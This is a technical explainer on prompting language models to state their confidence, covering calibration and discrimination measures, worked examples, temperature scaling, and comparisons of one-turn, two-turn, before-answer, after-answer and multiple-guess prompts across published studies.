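# Prompting language models to state their confidence: the strategies and how much the results depend on the prompt

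## What stated confidence is and how it is scored

Verbalized confidence is the confidence that a language model states in its output, either as a number ("85%") or as a phrase ("very likely"). Language models, which run assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They write right and wrong answers in the same fluent style, so a reader who sees only the answer can't easily tell whether it is right. An elicitation prompt instructs the model to state its confidence along with its answer, for example "Answer the question and give the probability that your answer is right." If the stated confidence is reliable, a user can accept the answers with high confidence and check those with low confidence. Its reliability depends on the model and, to a large degree, on how the prompt is written.

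The older alternative is to read confidence from token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that these measure uncertainty about wording, whereas stated confidence is about the claim itself. A claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low token probability in each phrasing.

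### Why researchers began to ask for a number

Developers turn a "base" model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant by training it on sample instructions and replies (instruction tuning) and often also on human judgements of which reply is better (preference fine-tuning, most commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The token probabilities of base models match their accuracy fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but this further training tends to worsen the match. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, and found that RLHF generally made the probabilities less reliable. They attribute this to RLHF pushing probability towards the answer people prefer, whereas a calibrated model would spread it according to how often each answer is right.

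The effect persists in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. Between the base versions and the tuned versions in their normal chat format, mean accuracy rose from about 68% to 73%, but the mean gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.06 to 0.22, where 0 is perfect. The increase varied widely between models. The gap went from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. Training caused most of the increase, and the chat format added only about 0.03. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning across open models whose tuning data differed. *Calibration as a First-Class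 Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes overconfidence partly to benchmarks, since most of them give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and so reward a confident guess.

The other reason for asking models to state their confidence was that it requires only the text of the response. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, noted that the commercial interfaces to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 returned text without token probabilities. They also doubted that token probabilities would show whether a statement is true. In "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", every word follows naturally from the last, but the sentence is false.

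Lin and colleagues trained a model to state calibrated confidence in words, and say they were the first to do so. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to its measured accuracy on that type of question. They trained on addition and subtraction, where GPT-3's median accuracy was 21%, and tested on questions with several correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), where it was 65%. On that test, the stated numbers had a mean squared error of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the untrained token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did better, with an error of 0.104 compared with 0.155 for the stated numbers.

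Lin and colleagues expected that models would need such training. A year later, Tian and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues skipped the training and asked for confidence in the prompt alone. Tian and colleagues found that the numbers stated by the chat models of 2023 were typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, which the researchers had to estimate by sampling ten answers to each question.

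That comparison is between two outputs of a tuned model, so it doesn't show whether asking for confidence undoes the harm of tuning. Results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest it does not. When they asked their six models for a percentage, every tuned chat version was worse calibrated than its base version, with a mean error of 0.61 for the tuned versions and 0.39 for the base versions. The errors are so large partly because the models were asked about all four options of each question, three of which were wrong, so a model that gives a high number to every option does badly.

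### The measures

Stated confidences can be good or bad in two ways that have little to do with each other. Calibration concerns their level: of the answers given 80%, 80% should be right. Formally, for every value c between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = c) = c.

Discrimination concerns their order, that is, whether right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones, whatever the level.

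**Expected calibration error (ECE)** estimates how far a model is from the formula above. The experimenter sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A lower ECE is better. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins, while Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, use 20. Because the result depends on the binning, Yang, Tsai and Yamada add SmoothECE, which replaces the bins with a smoothed curve. Tian and colleagues describe the gap in each bin as a "(squared)" error, which if taken literally would turn a gap of 0.30 into 0.09. ECE values from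 different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

**Selective-accuracy AUC** measures how accurate the answers are when the user keeps only the most confident ones. The answers are ranked by confidence, and accuracy is plotted for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on up to all of them. The measure is the area under that curve. It increases when the ranking improves, but also when the model gets more questions right. Tian and colleagues call this measure "AUC", which a reader can easily mistake for AUROC.

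**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. ECE lacks this property. Yang and colleagues set out the standard decomposition of the Brier score:

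Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, so it is high when accuracy differs widely from one level to another. Uncertainty equals a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy.

### Ten answers and three prompts

An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. Three prompts then each elicit a set of confidences for those ten answers.

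| Prompt | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Selective-accuracy AUC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 for every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.8 for the six right answers, 0.3 for the four wrong ones | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Under prompt A all ten answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, hence an ECE of 0.30. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer; all are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one 0.9² = 0.81, and the average over the ten is 0.33. Prompt C fills two bins. The six right answers have confidence 0.8 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.2; the four wrong ones have confidence 0.3 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.3. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. (The selective-accuracy column is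 the mean accuracy of the top one, top two and so on up to all ten answers, with ties in random order.)

Prompt B has the lowest ECE, even though its scores give no information about which four answers are wrong. A user of prompt C could discard every answer scored below 0.5 and keep six right ones, yet prompt C's ECE is barely better than prompt A's. Tian and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both warn of this problem. Yang and colleagues write that a constant score equal to the model's true accuracy would be "perfectly calibrated, but barely informative".

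The Brier score ranks the three prompts in the same order a user would, and its decomposition shows why. All three have the same uncertainty, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Prompt A has a calibration error of 0.09 and no resolution, so its score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Prompt B has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.24. Prompt C has a calibration error of 0.06, but its resolution of 0.24 cancels the uncertainty, so its score is 0.06.

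Prompt C also shows how ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of its answers were in a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.6, and the ECE would fall from 0.24 to 0 because underconfidence on the right answers would cancel out overconfidence on the wrong ones. Coarse bins can hide such errors, but very fine bins leave too few answers in each for a stable estimate of accuracy.

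### Correcting the level afterwards

A user who has some questions with known answers can repair a wrong level without touching the prompt. Temperature scaling adjusts all confidences with one parameter, b. For a single answer with stated confidence c, the scaled value is

cᵇ / (cᵇ + (1 − c)ᵇ).

This amounts to raising the odds to the power b. For example, a stated confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. With b = 0.3, the odds shrink to about 2.4 to 1, and the confidence becomes about 0.71. Values of b below 1 pull every confidence towards 0.5, which is the usual way to correct overconfidence, and values above 1 push it towards 0 or 1. The best b minimizes the negative log-likelihood on the questions with known answers. This penalty grows steeply as confidence in a wrong answer rises. Tian and colleagues split their questions into five parts, fitted b on one part, scored the other four,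 and averaged the results over the five possible choices of fitting part. A fifth of the data was enough to give a fairly stable value of b.

In the ten-answer example, a b of about 0.18 turns prompt A's 0.9 into 0.6, which makes A identical to B. Its ECE drops to 0, but its AUROC stays at 0.5 because a positive b never changes the order of the confidences. Prompt C benefits from a large b. At b = 4, its 0.8 becomes 0.996, its 0.3 becomes 0.03, and its ECE drops to about 0.02. Adjusting this one parameter can therefore fix poor calibration in a prompt that discriminates well, but it can't improve discrimination in a prompt that gives every answer the same confidence.

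The formula has two limitations. A confidence of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever b is, so scaling cannot bring an overconfident 0.9 down to 0.4 if the model is right only 40% of the time. A confidence of exactly 1 stays at 1 for every positive b, and a single wrong answer at 1 makes the log-likelihood penalty infinite. Since models often state 100%, users of the method must first cap such values, say at 0.99.

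### When the prompt changes the answers too

The three invented prompts all applied to the same ten answers, which is rarely the case when real prompts are compared. An instruction to reason step by step, or to list several guesses, changes the model's answers as well as its stated confidence, and most of the measures depend on both.

Suppose a new prompt leaves prompt A's confidence at 0.9 for every question but raises the number of right answers from six to nine. ECE falls from 0.30 to 0, the Brier score falls from 0.33 to 0.09, and selective-accuracy AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.90, slightly above prompt C's score with a perfect ranking. Only AUROC stays the same, at 0.5, because the confidences still don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

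Xiong and colleagues observed this with GPT-4. When prompted to reason first, it answered 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly and gave 100% confidence to every answer. Its ECE of 0.064 looks excellent but is just its error rate. They concluded that much of the fall in ECE under their prompts came from higher accuracy, while stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. Accuracy also confounds comparisons between models. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the better calibration of larger models to their higher accuracy and little of it to reduced overconfidence.

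The cleanest way to compare confidence prompts is to hold the answers fixed and vary only the request for confidence, as Lin and colleagues did when they scored GPT-3's confidence in answers it had already given. This is impossible when the strategy itself produces new answers, so a fair comparison then has to report accuracy and AUROC alongside ECE. AUROC does not depend on the share of correct answers, but it can still change when a prompt changes which mistakes the model makes. If the prompt removes the easy mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to tell from correct answers.

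### The designs of three benchmark studies

Three studies of 2023 and 2024 compared elicitation prompts side by side, and their designs differ enough to account for some of their disagreements.

| Study | Models | Questions | Prompts | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 5 chat models | 3 datasets, factual recall | One-stage and two-stage, with 1, 2 or 4 guesses; chain of thought; phrases | ECE, Brier score after scaling, selective-accuracy AUC |
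| Xiong and colleagues | 5 | 8 datasets, mostly reasoning | 5 prompts, plus methods that combine several samples | ECE, AUROC |
| Yang and colleagues | 11 | 10 datasets, nearly all multiple choice | 17 prompts | ECE, SmoothECE, diversity of the scores |

Tian and colleagues tested memory for facts with 1,000 questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), 1,000 from SciQ (science exams) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models answered in free text, so a judge had to decide whether, for example, "JFK" matches "John F. Kennedy". GPT-3.5 judged the answers for SciQ and TruthfulQA, and GPT-4 judged those for TriviaQA, where GPT-3.5 had disagreed too often with a human evaluator. The judge's errors affect every score. Xiong and colleagues (ICLR 2024) chose harder material, with two datasets each for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning (such as date calculations),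 plus the professional law and business ethics parts of MMLU. Yang and colleagues used nine multiple-choice datasets on science, logic, common sense and general knowledge, plus TriviaQA, their only dataset with free-text answers. The answer format alone changes how confident a model should be, because a blind guess is right fairly often on multiple-choice questions and almost never in free text.

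GPT-3.5 is the only model that all three studies tested. Tian and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-3, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 2 70B. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and eight open models from the Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 families, with 2 to 110 billion parameters. None of the models came out after July 2024.

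The three studies tested partly overlapping sets of prompts. Tian and colleagues used one-stage prompts, which ask for the answer and confidence in a single reply, and, on GPT-3.5 only, two-stage prompts, which ask for the answer first and the confidence in a second turn of the same conversation. They introduced the top-k prompt, which asks for k guesses with a probability for each; the most probable guess counts as the answer. They also tested chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Xiong and colleagues tested five prompts: a plain prompt, chain of thought, top-k, a prompt that asks for a confidence at each reasoning step, and self-probing, in which the model is shown its own answer in a new conversation and asked how likely it is to be correct. They compared all five only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using five datasets. Yang and colleagues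 used only single-reply prompts and varied the wording, the confidence scale and the number of worked examples. Seven of their 17 prompts are taken or adapted from the two earlier studies.

Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each dataset ten times and report 95% intervals, which cover the choice of questions but not the randomness of the models' replies. They count the distinct confidence values a prompt produces and measure their variance, which lets them detect a prompt that always yields the same number, but they do not report AUROC. Tian and colleagues do not report it either, and their selective-accuracy AUC changes with accuracy. Xiong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in the three studies on whether a prompt helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

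## Asking in one turn or two, and before or after the answer

The prompt writer can ask for confidence in the same message as the question or in a later one, and can have the model give the number before or after its answer.

### The procedures

In their one-stage template, Tian and colleagues ask the model in a single message for its best guess and "the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0 to 1. The model replies with the guess on one line and the probability on another. They begin their two-stage template with "Provide your best guess for the following question" and forbid any other words in the reply. After the model answers, they send a second message in the same conversation with the instruction "Provide the probability that your guess is correct".

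In both templates the answer comes first, and the model can't revise it when it writes the confidence rating. A one-stage prompt mentions confidence from the start, which could affect the choice of answer. In a two-stage exchange, the model answers as it would any ordinary question and only then receives the request for a rating.

Other designs ask for the confidence first. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) uses a system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's question) that requires a confidence between 0 and 1 and then the answer, in one reply. One prompt in *LLM Microscope* (2025) tells the model not to answer, only to rate its ability to answer correctly as an integer from 0 to 100. A companion prompt asks for the answer in one turn and the rating in the next.

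### One turn against two

Tian and colleagues tested two-stage prompts only on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The table gives the ECE of the stated numbers before and after temperature scaling.

| Guesses requested | Procedure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-stage | 0.068 / 0.076 | 0.234 / 0.084 | 0.389 / 0.256 |
| 1 | Two-stage | 0.131 / 0.099 | 0.340 / 0.203 | 0.431 / 0.245 |
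| 2 | One-stage | 0.050 / 0.053 | 0.132 / 0.050 | 0.361 / 0.115 |
| 2 | Two-stage | 0.047 / 0.045 | 0.169 / 0.040 | 0.395 / 0.101 |
| 4 | One-stage | 0.054 / 0.057 | 0.065 / 0.051 | 0.203 / 0.189 |
| 4 | Two-stage | 0.050 / 0.051 | 0.130 / 0.046 | 0.270 / 0.156 |

With one guess, the one-stage prompt was better calibrated on all three datasets, and on TriviaQA its calibration error was about half as large. On SciQ the two-stage prompt had an ECE of 0.340, worse than the 0.256 for probabilities estimated by sampling, which undercuts the paper's main finding in favour of stated confidence. Selective-accuracy AUC also fell with the two-stage prompt, from 0.879 to 0.855 on TriviaQA, from 0.744 to 0.677 on SciQ and from 0.545 to 0.483 on TruthfulQA. Part of that drop may come from the two prompts producing different answers.

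Asking for two guesses closes the gap on TriviaQA and narrows it on the other two datasets. After temperature scaling, the two-stage procedure does slightly better on all three, by 0.008 to 0.014. These differences are too small to favour either procedure, since with 1,000 questions an accuracy of about 60% already has a standard error of 0.015. With two or four guesses, the second turn mostly shifts the overall level of the stated confidences, so a user who can rescale them has little reason to prefer either procedure.

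With the one-guess prompt on SciQ, however, scaling brings the one-stage error down to 0.084 but leaves the two-stage error at 0.203. The two-stage error may remain high because that prompt produced many confidences of exactly 1, which scaling cannot change.

In the paper's appendix, the first message of the two-stage template for several guesses still includes a line for the probability of the first guess, apparently left over from the one-stage version. If the researchers used the template as printed, the model's input already mentioned probability when it was guessing, so the multi-guess comparison is not a clean test of one turn against two.

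A later test gave the opposite result for a single judgement. *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024) had a model rate the truthfulness of statements and give a score for how sure it was. Asking in two steps instead of one lowered ECE from 0.313 to 0.260 and the Brier score from 0.355 to 0.319. Accuracy rose from 64% to 66%, too little to account for the whole change in ECE. Both Brier scores were still worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% gets on any set of questions. The two-step scores carried some information, since judgements with a score above 50 were right 68.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for those below 50.

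Tian and colleagues write that the two procedures "sometimes differ drastically" and leave open how to make models less sensitive to the choice. The two tests differ on which procedure is better, and both predate the models of 2025 and 2026. They are a reason to try both procedures on the model being used, but they don't support a general rule.

### Two different probabilities

Whether the number comes before or after the answer matters for a more basic reason, because the position determines what the number is about. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two quantities as conditional probabilities. Let x be the question, z the reasoning the model writes, ŷ its answer, and c a variable that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Confidence stated before the answer estimates

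P(c = 1 | x),

the chance that the model will solve the question, taken over all the responses it might produce. Confidence stated afterwards estimates

P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ),

the chance that this particular answer is correct, given the reasoning that led to it. The probability before the answer is the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how often the model produces each response:

P(c = 1 | x) = Σ P(z, ŷ | x) × P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), summed over all pairs of z and ŷ.

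Suppose a model solves a problem in seven out of ten attempts. The best confidence to give before an attempt is 0.7, which has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that could check its finished work perfectly would give a confidence of 1 after each of the seven successes and 0 after each of the three failures, for a Brier score of 0. A perfect forecaster never does worse by waiting for the answer. Its gain depends on how much the probability of being right varies from one response to the next.

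At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. The true probability that this answer is correct is then 0 or 1 even before the model starts. Confidence is still harder to estimate before answering, because the model hasn't yet done the work that would show whether it can solve the problem.

Finlay and colleagues at Cohere's research lab used this distinction to train models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each reply contains a confidence, then reasoning and an answer, then a second confidence. During training, they sampled several replies to each problem. They rewarded the first confidence for being close to the share of those replies that were correct, and the second for being close to 1 if its own reply was correct and to 0 if it was not. When they swapped the two targets, ECE rose for both models on all three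 datasets from outside the training domain. On new problems from the mathematics dataset used for training, it rose only for the larger model.

On those mathematics problems, the late number from the 7B model had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.208 and 0.644 before this training. A comparison model trained to state confidence only before the answer had an AUROC of 0.681, while models trained to state it only afterwards had between 0.753 and 0.793. The gap in AUROC was much larger with the 30B model, at 0.508 for the before-only version and between 0.787 and 0.811 for the after-only versions. The before-only version had a very low ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was near chance, so it gave nearly the same number to every question, much like prompt B in the invented example above.

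This is weaker evidence against asking early than it appears. Finlay and colleagues found that the early number collapsed to a handful of values when they trained it together with the other rewards from the start. Their method avoids this by first training on the early number alone, for 400 of the 500 steps in the 7B case. The before-only comparison model apparently had no such phase, and it omits other parts of the method it imitates. Its AUROC may reflect failed training as much as the difficulty of judging a question before answering it.

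The model's stated confidence did move in the right direction between the first and second numbers in a single reply. On datasets outside the training domain, the 7B model on average raised its confidence by 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These revisions are modest, given that the researchers trained the model for this purpose and that its full reasoning came before the second number.

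### Before and after on models of 2026

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports the broadest test without special training. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on nine datasets in three domains: factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. Each domain contributed 1,800 samples. The model first received a problem and was told not to solve it, but to state its chance of success as a percentage. It then received the problem again and answered it. Finally, it gave the probability that its answer was correct. All models ran at temperature 0.

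In the table, each cell shows the value before the answer and then the value after it.

| Model | ECE, facts | ECE, logic | ECE, maths | AUROC, facts | AUROC, logic | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.38 → 0.32 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.34 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
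| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.23 | 0.41 → 0.39 | 0.34 → 0.31 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.38 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.37 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.22 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.32 → 0.29 | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.27 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
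| Qwen3 32B | 0.25 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.69 |

Confidence stated later had the lower ECE in 19 of the 21 comparisons and the higher AUROC in 20. The median gain was small, at 0.04 on each measure. Values varied by about 0.05 between repeated runs, so most comparisons are weak evidence on their own, but together they support asking for confidence later because nearly all of them favor it.

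Both exceptions that favour early confidence come from Claude Sonnet 4.6. On factual questions, its ECE was 0.07 before the answer and 0.08 after, which is practically a tie. On logic, its AUROC was 0.77 before the answer and 0.70 after, so the early confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, although the later confidence was better calibrated.

Kale reports the largest improvements in mathematics and suggests that working through a long problem reveals information that the question alone does not. The table supports this for calibration, because every model's ECE in mathematics fell by 0.03 to 0.08. For discrimination, the claim depends on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose AUROC rose from no better than chance to 0.79 when it stated its confidence later. The other six models gained only 0.02 to 0.04 in mathematics, and the open models gained more on factual questions.

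Kale's comparison mixes position with wording, because the early prompt also told the model to think briefly about the complexity of the problem, the number of steps and possible ways to fail, while the later prompt had no such list. Kale also selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. A strong model normally gets fewer than 35% of the questions wrong on many of these datasets, so the ECE values for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

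### Confidence with no answer at all

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes answer-free confidence estimation, which asks for confidence in one prompt and answers in another. The confidence prompt shows ten multiple-choice questions and tells the model to "estimate how many you can answer correctly", from 0 to 10. The researchers tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from the first half of 2024, on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level.

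They compared the method with several others, including a "quiz" prompt that has the model answer the ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. The quiz is the most useful comparison because the model gives a count in both. The table gives the average ECE over the nine combinations of subject and level.

| Prompt | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence for each question | 0.270 | 0.332 | 0.232 |
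| Ten answers, then a count | 0.247 | 0.387 | 0.179 |
| A count without answers | 0.145 | 0.138 | 0.132 |

The paper's column of averages swaps the values for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, as the figures for individual subjects show. The 58.4% reduction relative to the ordinary prompt that Xu and colleagues report for GPT-4o is therefore Claude 3 Sonnet's, and the reduction for GPT-4o is about 43%.

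The method helps mostly on hard subjects. On expert-level chemistry, where GPT-4o got little more than a third of the questions right, its ECE fell from 0.485 with the ordinary prompt to 0.161 without answers. On easy subjects, the method can make calibration worse. Llama 3 70B answered 90% of the college biology questions correctly, but its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171 because its estimates were now lower than its accuracy. Claude 3 Sonnet showed the same underconfidence. Xu and colleagues also found that these two models' estimates barely followed their accuracy from subject to subject, and that only GPT-4o's clearly did.

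This pattern suggests that leaving out the answer mainly lowers confidence. Lower confidence reduces the error where a model is overconfident and increases it where the model's confidence was already accurate. It doesn't necessarily improve discrimination, which Xu and colleagues did not measure. Their method cannot show which answers to check, because an estimate of seven right out of ten doesn't identify the three wrong ones. Kale's early prompt, by contrast, produced a number for each question, and on that task the later number usually did better.

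Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 free-text questions from each of two datasets. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the quiz prompt had an ECE of 0.42 and the ordinary prompt 0.56. The reported 0.06 for the answer-free prompt cannot be right, because accuracy was 36% and average confidence 25%, and ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between them, 0.11. Even at 0.11 or somewhat above, the answer-free prompt's ECE would be far lower than the other two, though this result is based on about ten confidence estimates, each covering ten questions.

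### When the model computes its confidence

Experiments on models' internals offer one explanation of why confidence stated later tends to do better. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence while answering or only when asked for it. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using trivia questions and prompts that suppressed step-by-step reasoning.

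The experiments examine the model's activations, the internal values it computes at each token. The two most important tokens are the line break directly after the answer and the colon directly before the stated confidence. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on a request that comes later. If confidence is already present there, the model formed it before receiving the request.

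Kumaran and colleagues found that the stated confidence depends on activations at the line break. They computed the direction in which activations differ between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. When they added it at the line break, the stated confidence rose or fell accordingly, but adding it one token later had no effect. They then replaced the line-break activations of a high-confidence question with those of a low-confidence one. The stated confidence dropped, even though the question and answer in the text had not changed. In a third test, they stopped the colon from drawing on the question and answer, which altered about 10% of the outputs, no more than a control did. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the colon from drawing on the line break altered about 21%.

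In these models, then, the stated confidence comes largely from an assessment that the model computes as it finishes the answer and retrieves later. This assessment reflects more than the probability of the answer's words. Token probabilities accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break accounted for 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer's first word had no effect on the confidence stated later.

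The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before it answers. But the effects were often partial, and Kumaran and colleagues describe this route as dominant but not the only one. They did not test prompts that ask for confidence before the answer. Their result shows that a model rating a finished answer uses information tied to that answer, which is not available when the model has to state its confidence first.

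The model forms the assessment whether or not the prompt has mentioned confidence, so it still has one under a two-stage prompt. If GPT-3.5 worked the same way, its poor two-stage results on SciQ must come from how it turned the assessment into a number.

That last step can fail badly. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B for an answer and then a percentage in a single reply. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations at the end of the answer reached 0.805, so the activations contained information that the stated number mostly left out. According to Seo and colleagues (2026), whom Cacioli cites, a main cause of overconfidence is that the stated number doesn't depend on the answer. A model with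 this problem rates the question even when the prompt tells it to rate the answer, so asking for confidence after the answer gains little.

### Choosing the order

Given Kale's results, asking for confidence after the answer is the better default when the confidence will be used to make a decision about that answer, such as whether to show it to a user or have a person check it. Asking for the answer and the confidence in one turn takes only one request. Using two turns is useful when the answers already exist, or when the request for confidence must not influence them. It also lets an experimenter try several confidence prompts on exactly the same answers.

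Asking for confidence before the answer helps a system decide how to handle a question. It can pass a hard question to a stronger model or run a search before paying for an attempt. Kale puts the cost of answering and then rating at 2.3 to 2.5 times that of asking for confidence alone. If a separate early request costs 1 unit and answering with a later rating costs 2.4, asking first about every question saves money only when the system diverts more than 1/2.4, or about 42%, of the questions. The break-even share is lower when answers involve long reasoning. A single reply that states the confidence first avoids the extra request, because software can stop the model before it answers if the number is too low.

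How well such routing works depends on the model and the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's early confidence would be a reasonable guide on logic questions, where its AUROC is 0.77, but no better than choosing at random in mathematics, where its AUROC is 0.50.

People who run an open model themselves can use its activations instead of its stated confidence. Kale trained a small predictor on the model's activations before it answers, using roughly 1,000 questions with known answers. Averaged over the five open models, the predictor's AUROC was 0.73 on facts, 0.70 on logic and 0.65 in mathematics, compared with about 0.66, 0.59 and 0.62 for the confidence the same models stated after answering. The predictor worked on new datasets from the same domain but not reliably across domains, so a router for mathematics would need mathematics questions in its training set.

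## Asking for several guesses with probabilities

A top-k prompt makes the model list several guesses and give a probability for each, whereas a model that gives a single guess can rate it without naming any alternatives.

### The procedure

1. The prompt asks for the guesses. The version used by Xiong and colleagues begins "Provide your K best guesses and the probability that each is correct" and sets a scale from 0% to 100%. The prompt should also fix a layout, such as one numbered line per guess, so that a program can read the reply.
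2. The program extracts the k guesses and their probabilities. If one is missing or a number is out of range, it sends the request again.
3. The program takes the guess with the highest probability as the answer, and that probability as the confidence. This guess need not be the first on the list.
4. The program adds up the probabilities and corrects them if the total is above 1.

In an invented example, a model is asked which country has the most islands and answers "Sweden" with a confidence of 0.95. When asked for four guesses with probabilities, it gives Sweden 0.60, Finland 0.20, Norway 0.15 and Indonesia 0.10. Its top answer is still Sweden, but with a confidence of 0.60. On average, 0.60 gets the better Brier score if answers of this kind are right less than 77.5% of the time, which is the midpoint between 0.60 and 0.95, and 0.95 does better if they are right more often.

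The four probabilities add up to 1.05, which is impossible for answers that exclude one another. Such totals are common. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites a comparison by Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2026) in which the probabilities often summed to more than 1 and the model remained overconfident. Tian and colleagues use the highest probability as it stands. The alternative is to divide it by the total, but only when the total exceeds 1:

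confidence = p_max / max(1, p₁ + … + p_k)

In the example, dividing by the total gives 0.60 / 1.05 = 0.57. If the total is below 1, the remainder belongs to answers the model did not list, so dividing would wrongly assign it to the listed ones.

Division never changes which guess ranks first on a question, but unlike temperature scaling, it can change the order of confidences across questions. Suppose a model gives 0.9 and 0.8 to its two guesses on one question, and 0.8 and 0.1 on another. The first question has the higher confidence before division, but afterwards its confidence is 0.53, while the second question's is still 0.8. This reordering can raise or lower AUROC.

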